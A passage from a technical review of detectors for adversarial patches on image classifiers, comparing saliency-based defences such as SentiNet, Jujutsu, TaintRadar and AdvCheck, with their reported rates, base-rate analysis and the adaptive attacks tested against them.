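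| Network and attack | Energy, ordinary (%) | Energy, hidden (%) | Success, ordinary (%) | Success, hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, targeted | 76.26 | 6.80 | 99.98 | 77.88 |
| VGG19, untargeted | 50.87 | 2.61 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| ResNet-34, targeted | 61.9 | 8.2 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet-121, targeted | 71.3 | 5.3 | 99.9 | 93.6 |

Hiding the patch made targeted attacks less successful, especially on VGG19. Even there, only 2.95% of the pictures kept their original label, so most of the failed attacks still caused an error other than the intended one. Hiding the patch did not make the untargeted attack less successful. The difficulty of hiding a targeted patch therefore doesn't help a defender who only needs to prevent mistakes.

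Patches that failed to produce the target label can explain at most a little of the low energy on VGG19. Even if every failed patch had no energy, the successful ones would have averaged only 8.7%, about the same as in a uniform map.

A patch that leaves an unusually dark area in the map could still be detected. To avoid this, Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches to raise the map's values in the opposite corner. These patches held 14.99% of the energy and the opposite corner held 7.57%, which is much closer to a uniform map. Of these patches, 83.5% produced the target label. A detector that looks for both dark and bright areas would therefore also have trouble finding them.

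Training a network to produce better maps did not prevent the attack either. GAIN is trained with object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps match those outlines more closely. On Pascal VOC photographs, hidden patches reduced the energy from 37.90% to 3.2% without lowering the attack's success rate.

Subramanya and colleagues checked whether the patches were also hidden from one other explanation method, occlusion, which slides a small black box across the picture and records how much the score falls at each position. On GAIN, ordinary patches held 80.44% of the energy in the occlusion maps, and patches hidden from Grad-CAM held 31.59%. That is still nearly four times the patch's share of the area, although they describe the patches as hidden in both maps. The hiding transferred only partly, so occlusion would still give a defender a useful clue against this attack. But the attack did not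 optimise against occlusion, so the result doesn't show how well occlusion would work against an attack that did.

Some patches draw little Grad-CAM energy even though they weren't designed to avoid it. Subramanya and colleagues made ordinary universal patches for the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, and 17 of them contained at least 47.7% of the Grad-CAM energy. The patch for "horse" contained 16.9%, the one for "potted plant" 1.1% and the one for "bus" 0.0%, yet all three produced their target label more than 92% of the time. A Grad-CAM detector could therefore miss certain target classes altogether, and an average over many classes would conceal this.

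Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. They reason that a correct map should highlight the patch, because the attacker changed nothing else. But the patch can cause the label to change without containing all the evidence for the new label. As Göpfert and colleagues point out, the network uses the entire picture, and pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to both the old label and the new one.

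The network's structure may also cause the map to highlight an area away from the distortion. In VGG19, Grad-CAM maps each cell of its 14-by-14 grid to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but the cell's value depends on a much larger part of the picture. A patch could therefore activate cells outside its own area on the map. The features would be where Grad-CAM shows them, but the pixels that produced them would be somewhere else, so a detector would still examine the wrong part of the picture.

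### Guided backpropagation and the picture's own edges

DW and ADAV, Mu's video defence, use guided backpropagation, which has a different weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

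Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed nearly the same as the weights became random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A map that passes the tests can still be unreliable, as the patches hidden from Grad-CAM show, but one that fails them can hardly explain why a network chose a particular label.

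Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. They started with a small network whose filters are random. Let $y$ be a small piece of the picture and $w$ a filter whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The filter is active only if $w^T y > 0$, meaning that it happens to point in roughly the same direction as $y$. Averaging the active filters cancels everything except that shared direction:

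$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf 1(w^T y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

Guided backpropagation adds up active filters with positive weights only, so the sum reproduces $y$, a piece of the picture, and the pieces together reproduce the whole. Ordinary backpropagation also uses negative weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave random noise. In a trained network, the filters respond only to certain patterns, especially edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the picture, and the class still makes little difference to the result.

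Nie and colleagues confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures by computing maps for two random classes from each picture. The plain gradient maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps. Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map. People could not read the class from guided backpropagation maps either. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 people which of two objects such a map depicted, and the participants were right 44.44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

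These results suggest that DW may succeed by detecting much the same sharpness as LGS does, using the classifier as an elaborate edge detector. A patch has many sharp edges, so a map that partly redraws the picture will include the patch whether or not it determines the label. If this explains DW's success, DW would also mark patches that have no effect on the label and harmless objects with similar detail.

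This reading has to explain why DW damaged clean pictures more than attacked ones in Naseer and colleagues' tests. They attributed the difference to the label for which DW computes the map, but guided backpropagation depends only weakly on the label. If their version of DW divided the map by its largest value before thresholding it, a strong patch could instead have pushed the object's values below the threshold. One could test this by computing DW's map for the original label in an attacked picture. If the patch still stood out, its prominence would depend little on the attacker's label.

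Guided backpropagation may not be as insensitive as the first tests suggested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two items, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the relevant item and differed visibly from those of a random network. A photograph with an object and a patch also has two items that could explain the label. But these maps came from networks trained for different tasks, such as recognising either a shape or a digit. A patch detector has only one network, and the map must change when that network's label does.

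### Maps that change for other reasons

A map may also change when there is no patch. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) altered explanations without changing the label by faintly blending in parts of a photograph from the network's second-choice class. At one of the weaker settings, the plain gradient map of a ResNet-18 changed by 48.9% (the total difference between the two maps divided by the total of the original), while the network's confidence changed by only about one percentage point.

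For patch detection, the random-noise control is more informative than the attack, because noise at the same setting changed the ResNet-18 map by 40.1%, nearly as much as the attack did. For a vision transformer, the attack changed the map by 49.8% and noise changed it by 23.6%. A detector that treats an unusual gradient map as evidence of tampering therefore has to tolerate large changes caused by ordinary camera noise. This matters most for detectors that compare maps pixel by pixel, because a dense cluster could stay in place even if most individual values changed.

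Sarpong and Commey attribute the instability to the function a ReLU network computes, whose graph is made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the boundaries, so a tiny change to the input that crosses a boundary can change the saliency map abruptly while barely changing the score. SmoothGrad reduces this effect.

Combining several kinds of map also helps. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) describes an attack that makes the map show no influence in a central square covering a quarter of the picture. An aggregate of several explanation methods preserved far more of the original map than any single method, though the attack still had some effect. This fits the partial transfer from Grad-CAM to occlusion, since an attack that hides a patch from one method may leave traces in another method's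 map. An attacker who knows which methods the defender combines can try to optimise against all of them.

A defender can choose a saliency map method by testing how well each candidate locates known patches. *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019) proposes this test for grading explanation methods in general. The test uses pictures in which an adversarial patch changes the label to the target, and measures how well each method identifies the patch area. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) included this measure in a comparison on eight datasets in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They found that quality measures seem to capture different properties, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. A method that scores well on other measures or datasets may therefore be poor at finding patches, so the defender has to test it on their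 own classifier and pictures, including with patches optimised to stay out of the map.

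## SentiNet, Jujutsu and TaintRadar: testing what a salient region does

In a clean photograph of a robin, the robin is usually a strongly salient region too. DW blacks out any region that is dense and salient enough, so it often damages clean pictures. SentiNet, Jujutsu and TaintRadar use a saliency map only to choose a region, and then test what that region does. SentiNet and Jujutsu paste it into other pictures and check whether the classifier gives them the original picture's label. TaintRadar removes part of it and measures how far the original label falls in the classifier's ranking.

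### How SentiNet works

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) was designed to detect universal patches. A universal patch has to outweigh everything else in a picture, so a region containing one should produce the same label when pasted into almost any other picture. *SentiNet* also covers networks that an attacker has tampered with in advance so that a particular pattern, called a trigger, produces a chosen label.

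SentiNet works in five steps:

1. An algorithm called selective search divides the picture into segments along its edges and patterns, and the classifier labels each segment. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels that differ from the label of the whole picture. For a photograph of a dog with a "toaster" patch, one of them should be "dog".
2. SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keeps everything above 15% of the maximum as a mask. It makes a mask for each of the other two labels in the same way and subtracts it from the original mask. If the "toaster" mask covers both the patch and the dog's head, subtracting the "dog" mask should leave only the patch.
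3. It pastes the masked region onto 100 clean test images and counts how many of them the classifier now gives the predicted label.
4. It fills the same area of each test image with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and records the classifier's average confidence.
5. It compares the two numbers with a boundary fitted to clean pictures.

The inert pattern controls for size, because a large region can change a label just by covering the object underneath. The figures below are invented, but they show how the control separates this effect from the effect of the region's content.

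| Region | Test images that take on its label | Average confidence with noise instead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toaster" patch | 92 of 100 | 0.85 | attack |
| Small bird | 3 of 100 | 0.85 | clean |
| Dog that fills most of the picture | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | clean |

SentiNet pastes each salient region onto other images, then repeats the test with noise in place of the region. The region showing a dog changes many labels, but the noise also leaves the classifier unsure, so SentiNet attributes the changes to the dog covering part of each image. Only the adversarial patch changes many labels while the classifier stays confident with noise in the same area.

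To fit the boundary, SentiNet plots each clean picture as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the count on the vertical. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest clean point in each and fits a curve through them. It flags a picture whose point lies too far above the curve, using a margin estimated from the clean points that also lie above it. The defender therefore needs no examples of attacks, but the clean pictures must be representative of those the classifier will process.

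### SentiNet's results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks. All the detection rates count only attacks that changed the label.

| Network | Attack | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, faces | trigger (noise as the inert pattern) | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16, faces | trigger (chequered inert pattern) | 99.2 | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, road signs | trigger: a yellow flower | 85.0 | 13.1 |
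| VGG-16, ImageNet | Brown patch | 98.5 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | two Brown patches | 99.2 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | printed Brown patch, on video | 93.7 | 9.8 |

The paper's main figures are an average detection rate of 96.22% and an average true negative rate of 95.36% (a false alarm rate of 4.64%). These are means of the first five rows, which leave out the printed patch and count the face network twice, although it was by far the easiest case. The Brown patches covered about a quarter of the picture, far more than the 10% they need to work reliably.

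The road-sign network gave the worst results. Chou and colleagues attribute this to its coarse 12 by 12 Grad-CAM grid, which made the masks include parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger. The pasted region then contained a mix of features, and the points for attacked and clean images overlapped.

### The base rate

SentiNet's false alarm rate of 4.64% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of pictures that carry an attack, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. The number of false alarms for each attack caught is

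$$\frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,D}.$$

If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, a million pictures include 100 attacked ones, and SentiNet catches about 96 of them. It also flags 4.64% of the 999,900 clean pictures, or about 46,400, so only about one alarm in 480 is real.

This problem is well known in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument about detecting network intrusions and finds that developers still underestimate how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, alongside the detection rate. SentiNet's precision in this example is about 0.2%.

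If there is one attack for every 10,000 clean pictures, SentiNet would have to flag no more than about one clean picture in 10,400 for half of its alarms to be real. Chou and colleagues tested it on 400 clean ImageNet pictures, which is too few to establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of the 400, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 75 false alarms for each attack.

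For video, Chou and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over ten frames, and report that this would have given the right answer throughout their footage of a banana with and without a printed patch. Voting removes errors that come and go between frames. It helps much less if an object in the scene keeps triggering false alarms, because consecutive frames show the same object.

### Attacks on SentiNet's own components

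Chou and colleagues describe seven attacks by someone who knows how SentiNet works, but they ran experiments only on those aimed at the Grad-CAM map. An attacker who could add noise to the entire image could reproduce any heatmap. When the noise was confined to one corner, the attacker could not move the heatmap's highlighted area to the opposite corner, and it stayed near the noise.

In the most informative test, Chou and colleagues tried to hide the patch. They optimised patches to produce the label "toaster" while keeping the Grad-CAM map dim, and varied the weight given to each goal. They made 40 patches for each weighting and pasted each into 100 photographs. At the best weighting for the attacker, only about 10% of the attacks both changed the label and stayed out of the mask.

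Subramanya and colleagues had far more success in hiding targeted patches from Grad-CAM, but they made a separate patch for each photograph. To get past SentiNet's first stage on any photograph, a universal patch has to fool the classifier and stay hidden from Grad-CAM on all of them. SentiNet's resistance to hidden universal patches is therefore little evidence that it would resist a patch made for one photograph.

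Chou and colleagues address the remaining attacks with arguments rather than experiments. An attacker might build a second class into part of the patch so that the subtraction step removes that part from the mask. The researchers think such a patch would be very hard to make, because it would have to stop working without that part. An attacker who tampers with the network could train it to treat the inert pattern as an example of the target class, but the defender can choose the pattern after training and check how the network responds to it.

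Using a large patch is a simpler way to evade SentiNet. Chou and colleagues found that semi-transparent patches covering more than 35% of the picture fell below the boundary while still succeeding 90% of the time. Noise over such a large area also lowers the classifier's confidence, so the control no longer separates the patch from a large clean object. Chou and colleagues question whether such a large change still counts as an attack, since a large enough photograph of a real toaster has the same effect.

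### How Jujutsu works

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) keeps the pasting test but changes how the defence finds the region and where it pastes that region. It uses SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM. Since a SmoothGrad map has a value for every pixel, a single bright pixel on the object can have a higher value than any pixel in the patch. Jujutsu therefore replaces each value with the average over the 51 by 51 pixels around it. A lone pixel with the value 1 adds 1/2601, or about 0.0004, to that average, while a patch filled with values of 0.2 keeps an average of about 0.2 wherever the window lies inside it.

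Jujutsu draws a square around the highest point of the averaged map. The square covers about 20% of the picture, so it can contain a patch covering 5% to 7% even if the highest point is not at the patch's centre. Jujutsu then picks two clean pictures from a set the attacker has not seen and pastes the square over the least salient part of each. It raises an alarm only if the classifier gives both pictures the same label as the original.

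After an alarm, Jujutsu blanks some or all of the pixels in the original square and uses a generative network to fill them with plausible content. If the label changes, Jujutsu reports an attack and returns the new label. Otherwise, it cancels the alarm, because the square evidently did not determine the label.

The table gives results for Brown patches that fully repaint the pixels in the square, averaged over patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the picture.

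| Dataset | Detection rate before repainting (%) | False alarm rate before repainting (%) | Detection rate after repainting (%) | False alarm rate after repainting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 96.9 | 4.0 | 96.9 | 1.74 |
| ImageNette (10 of those classes) | 99.9 | 8.8 | 99.7 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (307 people's faces) | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.00 |
| Place365 (365 kinds of scene) | 99.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 0.20 |

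On average across the four datasets, Jujutsu detected 95.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.33% of clean pictures before repainting and 0.71% afterwards. If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, its false-alarm rate of 1.74% on ImageNet still means about 180 false alarms for each attack caught, compared with about 20 on Place365.

### Two sources of false alarms

Chen and colleagues note that Jujutsu can flag a clean picture when the pasted square covers the main object in the new picture, leaving the classifier nothing else to label. In one example, a square containing part of a sloth bear hid the object in the other picture, and the classifier answered "sloth bear". Pasting over the least salient part of the new picture makes this less likely. In a test with patches covering 10% of the picture, the false alarm rate was 1.55% with this placement and 2.9% with random placement.

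The other source of error is a square that contains the whole object. Chen and colleagues pasted a Chihuahua next to a wading bird called a dowitcher, and the classifier labelled the result "Chihuahua". The dog did not cover the bird, so a better position could not have prevented the error. This is probably why false alarms were more common in the two object datasets, since a square can hold an entire small bird but only part of a face or a patio.

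Repainting cancels some of these false alarms, particularly if Jujutsu blanks only part of the square. With half of the pixels blanked, the classifier could still recognise the Chihuahua, so Jujutsu cancelled the alarm. With three quarters blanked, the label changed and the false alarm remained. But blanking fewer pixels can also leave a real patch working. On ImageNet, blanking 25% of the square gave a false alarm rate of 0.34% and a detection rate of 53.7%, compared with 0.95% and 93.6% for blanking 50%.

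The size of the square matters even more. Chen and colleagues varied it on ImageNet and measured the rates after repainting:

| Share of the picture in the square | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 91.93 | 0.08 |
| 16% | 94.89 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 97.66 | 1.66 |
| 25% | 98.93 | 4.34 |
| 30% | 99.07 | 7.82 |

Widening the square from 12% to 30% of the picture raised the detection rate by about seven percentage points but made false alarms almost a hundred times as common. A larger square contains more whole objects and leaves more for the generative network to reconstruct. When attacks are rare, the smallest square in this table would be the best choice. At one attack per 10,000 images, it would raise about nine false alarms for each attack caught. But the defender has to know that the patch will fit inside it. When Chen and colleagues filmed a printed patch next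 to a phone, they had to enlarge the square to about 40% of the picture, and the false alarm rate was 5.52% with full repainting.

### The comparison with SentiNet

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues measured a detection rate of 73.04% for SentiNet and 96.89% for Jujutsu, with false alarm rates of 7.66% and 1.74%. Jujutsu's lower false alarm rate is partly due to its repainting step, which SentiNet lacks. Before repainting, Jujutsu's rate was about 4%.

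Chen and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to SentiNet's subtraction step. If the patch is also salient for one of the other proposed classes, subtraction removes it from the mask. This can't be the whole explanation, since SentiNet as published also tests the mask before subtraction. But that mask may include much of the original object, which makes the pasted region larger and the control less clear.

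The patches were also much smaller than those Chou and colleagues used, and the network was ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt SentiNet for VGG-16 and came close to the original result, detecting 98.11% of attacks with about 4% false alarms. SentiNet's published performance can therefore be reproduced under its original conditions, but it may not hold for other networks and patch sizes.

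The averaging step accounts for part of Jujutsu's advantage. It raised the detection rate for patches covering 10% of the picture from 91.93% to 98.35%. On six other ImageNet networks, Jujutsu detected 97.75% to 99.92% of attacks, with false alarm rates of 0.67% to 3.47%, so its results depend less on the choice of network.

### Attacks on Jujutsu

Chen and colleagues tried to hide a patch from Jujutsu by adding a penalty for high SmoothGrad values inside it. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to an average of 4.9%. They conclude that a patch can't control the label while keeping its saliency low enough to stay outside Jujutsu's square.

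The attack was weaker than it could have been. Each step has to compute a full SmoothGrad map, so the attack averaged 5 noisy copies instead of 50 and trained each patch on 200 pictures instead of 2,000. Training one patch still took about 18 days. The penalty also pushed every saliency value in the patch towards zero, but a patch only has to be less salient than some other part of the picture to escape detection, and a real object may already be salient enough.

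Another attack targeted the repainting step. Chen and colleagues optimised patches to keep working with half of their pixels missing, and between 28% and about 60% of the attacks succeeded when Jujutsu blanked half of the square. When it blanked the whole square, 22% still succeeded on average. On ImageNet, the new patch worked on 76.8% of pictures instead of 99%, and Jujutsu missed 23.5% of the attacked images. The patch's lower reliability helped it escape detection, because Jujutsu raises an alarm only when the patch also works on both of the other pictures.

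If a patch works on a share $s$ of pictures, and its success on one picture is independent of its success on another, it will change the labels of both test pictures with probability $s^2$. For the smallest patches on CelebA, $s$ was 83.22%, which gives an expected detection rate of 69.3%, close to Jujutsu's actual rate of 69.09%. On ImageNet, Jujutsu did better than the formula predicts, so independence is only a rough approximation. Still, a patch that works on few pictures is hard to detect by pasting it into others.

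### Can a clean region carry its label?

SentiNet and Jujutsu replace DW's assumption about clean saliency maps with one about transfer. They assume that pasting an attacked region into other images makes the classifier give them the same label, and that pasting a region from a clean image does not, but either assumption can be false.

Brown and colleagues used a real toaster as a control, and its weak effect supports the first half, but one object isn't enough to tell how often others behave differently.

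Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, tested many more. They pasted pieces of natural photographs into other photographs at random positions, each piece covering about 15% of the picture. They counted a piece as successful if it raised the share of pictures labelled as the target class by at least 50 percentage points. In one experiment, they cut the pieces from the centres of photographs of the target class and pasted them into photographs of a class that the network often confuses with it. They screened these pieces and kept the most effective ones, of which 10.4% succeeded.

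The 10.4% overstates the risk for an average clean region because of the screening and because similar classes are easier to confuse. SentiNet and Jujutsu choose their test pictures at random, so most will show something different from the region. Casper and colleagues also tried dissimilar classes, with clothing in the original photographs and traffic-related targets such as "fire engine". Only one of 1,000 natural pieces succeeded. But they had excluded any piece for which the target class was among the network's ten most likely labels, so the test doesn't cover pictures of actual fire engines. Jujutsu's tests give more direct evidence of false alarms, since before repainting, about 4% of clean ImageNet pictures had a region that transferred its label to two other pictures.

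Some ordinary regions affect a network's output much more than their size suggests. Networks such as CLIP, which match pictures to written labels, also respond to words in the picture. *SCAM* (2025) contains 1,162 photographs of objects next to a handwritten note with an unrelated word on it. Although nobody had optimised the notes against a network, the 99 vision-language models evaluated on these pictures had an average accuracy drop of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026).

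A note that says "iPod" on an apple is an attack, and a transfer test would be right to flag it. But a jar of honey with "HONEY" on its label is a clean picture, and pasting that label onto other pictures may well get them classified as "honey" too. A transfer test can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how strongly a region changes the classification, not whether the region belongs in the picture. No one has published a test of SentiNet or Jujutsu on CLIP, so we don't know how often this would cause false alarms.

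Models that control robots show the same weakness. In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), pasting in an ordinary picture of a robot's gripper reduced a model's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in another. An optimised patch reduced it to 46.8% and 26.0%. The gripper is also normally in such a robot's view.

### Attacks that do not transfer

The other half of the assumption fails when the attacker needs the classifier to mislabel only one picture, or one kind of picture. Li and colleagues call such attacks partial rather than universal. They tested SentiNet on patches optimised on 1, 4 or 16 photographs, always for the label "toaster" and placed in the bottom right corner. The table gives SentiNet's detection rate in per cent.

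| Patch size | Made from 1 photograph | Made from 4 | Made from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.33 | 78.38 | 87.93 |
| Medium | 81.28 | 99.48 | 100.00 |
| Large | 57.25 | 97.49 | 99.75 |

SentiNet still caught more than half of the patches made from a single photograph, which means many of them also worked on other pictures, although the optimisation didn't require it. When Li and colleagues optimised single-photograph patches to work at several sizes, SentiNet's detection rate fell further, to 58.41% for medium patches and 3.85% for small ones.

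Adversarial eyeglasses are a more extreme case, in which the attacker prints a pattern on spectacle frames so that a face recognition network mistakes the wearer for someone else. The pattern only has to work on one person's face, and it exploits features of that face. Li and colleagues made 978 successful attacks, and SentiNet flagged 0.72% of them, a lower rate than the roughly 2% of clean faces it flagged. When SentiNet pasted the glasses onto other people's faces, the network identified almost none of them as the person the attacker had chosen.

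Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, deliberately produced the same failure in networks that read traffic signs. As in an ordinary backdoor attack, they added pictures with a trigger and a false label to the training data, but they also added correctly labelled pictures of other signs with the same trigger. The network learned to respond to the trigger mainly on one kind of sign. In one version, it mislabelled 98.0% of those signs and 4.7% of the others. Even when Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact location of the trigger, its results for the attacked pictures fell among those for clean ones. Since SentiNet didn't have to find the region, the failure was in its transfer test.

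An attacker may not need to optimise a pattern. Casper and colleagues found that pictures of cats made their network label envelopes as cartons. If SentiNet cut out the cat and pasted it into random photographs, the network would probably label few of them as cartons, so SentiNet would probably miss the attack.

Untargeted attacks raise a related problem because they don't push pictures towards one particular label, which Jujutsu's pasting test relies on. Chen and colleagues had to switch off the test for these attacks and repaint every picture instead. With this change, the defence restored the right label in 55.15% of attacked pictures and had a false alarm rate of 44%.

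### TaintRadar: removing the region

Li and colleagues designed TaintRadar to detect partial attacks as well as universal ones. It removes a region from the image being tested and measures how far the predicted label falls in the ranking of all labels by score, so it doesn't need other images. In a preliminary test on 200 images, they removed the most influential pixels 100 at a time, and the label fell faster in attacked images than in clean ones.

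Removal alone is not a reliable test. If the critical region of a clean picture covers most of a cat, removing it will also send "cat" far down the list. TaintRadar therefore tries to narrow the region so that it still covers most of a patch but almost none of a clean object.

It begins with a variant of Grad-CAM. Ordinary Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ by how much it raises the score $S_c$ of the predicted class. TaintRadar also gives a feature map credit for lowering the scores of other classes:

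$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{ZT}\sum_{i,j}\left[(1-p_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{s\neq c} p_s\,\frac{\partial S_s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right].$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map and $p_s$ is the classifier's probability for class $s$. If $p_c$ is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish. To prevent this, TaintRadar divides the scores by $T = 2$ before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. It then takes the region where the resulting map exceeds 15% of its maximum and covers that region of the image with a filler such as random noise.

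Covering this region raises the scores of other labels it had suppressed. TaintRadar takes the $K$ labels whose scores rise most and, for each one, computes a map of the part of the original image that had lowered that label's score. It then keeps only the area common to all $K$ maps.

Suppose $K = 3$ and we number the cells of the grid. In an attacked picture, the three maps might mark cells {4, 5, 6}, {4, 5} and {4, 5, 7}, which share cells 4 and 5. In a clean picture of a cat, the ear might suppress one rival label and the tail another, so that the maps mark {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {7, 8} and share no cells. TaintRadar then fills the common area, classifies the picture again, and raises an alarm if the original label falls by more than a set number of places.

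TaintRadar thus assumes that different parts of a clean object suppress different rival labels, while a patch suppresses them all from one place. Li and colleagues reason that an attacker usually leaves the original object visible, so the patch must suppress the object's own label and similar ones. The assumption seems least likely to hold for a clean image of one small, compact object, such as a golf ball on grass, where all the evidence is in one place.

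### TaintRadar's results

Li and colleagues set the two parameters on clean pictures, aiming for a false alarm rate of 6%. For ImageNet, the resulting values were nine labels and a permitted fall of two places. TaintRadar then flagged 6.25% of 400 new clean pictures. It detected between 91.5% and 99.7% of attacks with the patches listed in the table of SentiNet's results. Patches made from one photograph and from sixteen gave similar rates. When Li and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate to 3%, the detection rate dropped by no more than four percentage points, so the higher false alarm rate does not explain TaintRadar's advantage over SentiNet.

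Patches in random positions were harder to detect because some covered the main object. Removing such a patch doesn't bring the object back, so the classifier has less evidence for the correct label and may still rank the attacker's label near the top. For large patches made from sixteen photographs at a single size, the detection rate fell from 97.25% in the corner to 71.18% in random positions.

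Eyeglasses cause the same difficulty because they lie across the eyes, which face recognition networks rely on heavily. The critical region of a clean face was also large, so Li and colleagues had to use stricter settings (thirteen labels and a fall of more than thirteen places) to keep false alarms down. TaintRadar detected 73.42% of the eyeglasses attacks with a false alarm rate of 5.50%, while SentiNet detected only 0.72% of them.

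In a filmed test with a banana and a printed patch, TaintRadar detected 88.63% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged one of 600 clean frames. That is far below its 6.25% false alarm rate on ImageNet's varied photographs, but all 600 frames showed the same banana. If one picture in 10,000 were an attack, the ImageNet rate would mean more than 600 false alarms per attack, somewhat more than with SentiNet. However, Li and colleagues found TaintRadar much faster, at about 0.08 seconds per picture compared with 7.73 for SentiNet on the same computer.

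An attacker who knows about the ranking test can aim for a label that the classifier already ranks highly for the clean picture. If the classifier's second choice for a photograph is "tiger cat", a patch can push that label into first place, and removing the patch will only return it to second, which is too small a fall to raise an alarm. Li and colleagues tried this with patches for pictures of a single class, and TaintRadar's detection rate was 68.44%. The attacker can't freely choose the label, but this doesn't matter if they only want the classifier to be wrong.

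Li and colleagues also used BPDA to attack the whole procedure, replacing the hard thresholds with smooth curves that became steeper as the optimisation went on. When the attacker controlled 7% of the picture, 25% of the attacks succeeded. They compare the remaining 75% with the 5% accuracy that Chiang and colleagues measured for DW. This comparison overstates TaintRadar's robustness, because the attack was weak. Even without TaintRadar, it changed the label of only 79 of the 200 pictures, and it never produced its target label, "toaster".

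## AdvCheck and other detectors of irregular gradients

SentiNet, Jujutsu and TaintRadar pick out one region of a picture and test it. AdvCheck and several related detectors instead judge the picture by its gradients as a whole. Most were designed to detect faint noise spread over every pixel, and none of the papers that introduced AdvCheck, GRED, GradID, the Mimetic Detector and two saliency-based detectors tested its detector on an adversarial patch. The closest attack in those tests was JSMA, which changes a few pixels strongly, but those pixels can lie anywhere in the picture. The detectors' ability to find a local distortion therefore has to be inferred from what they measure.

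### AdvCheck's local gradient

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, define the local gradient of a picture $x$ at layer $i$ of the classifier as

$$\mu_i(x) = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \varphi_i(x)},$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is the layer's output and $y_c$ is the classifier's confidence in the label it predicts. "Local" refers to a single layer of the network, not to a region of the picture. The local gradient has one value for each unit in the layer, which gives the rate at which the confidence changes with that unit's output. AdvCheck normally uses the layer between the convolutional part of the network and the final fully connected part.

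Chen and colleagues found that these values could be about a thousand times larger for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones. The likely reason is softmax, the last step of the classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes and a single linear layer, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, between the chosen layer and softmax. If the predicted class has probability $p$, the local gradient is

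$$\mu = p(1-p)(w_1 - w_2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$ and 0.24 at $p = 0.6$, about 2,400 times as large, although the weights are the same. On this account, a large local gradient mainly shows that the classifier is unsure. The paper describes $y_c$ as a value before softmax, but then every picture with the same label would have the same local gradient in a network with one linear layer after the chosen one, so the experiments probably used the probabilities.

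To train the detector, Chen and colleagues take 10 to 15 clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly and make 200 to 300 misclassified pictures by adding random noise to clean ones until the label changes. A small fully connected network then learns to tell the two groups apart by their local gradients. This training set contains no attacked pictures, but the detector worked about equally well when trained on attacked pictures instead.

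### What AdvCheck flags

Chen and colleagues tested AdvCheck on six networks and eight attacks, using CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and part of ImageNet. It detected 92.85% to 100% of the attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 0% to 5% of the clean ones.

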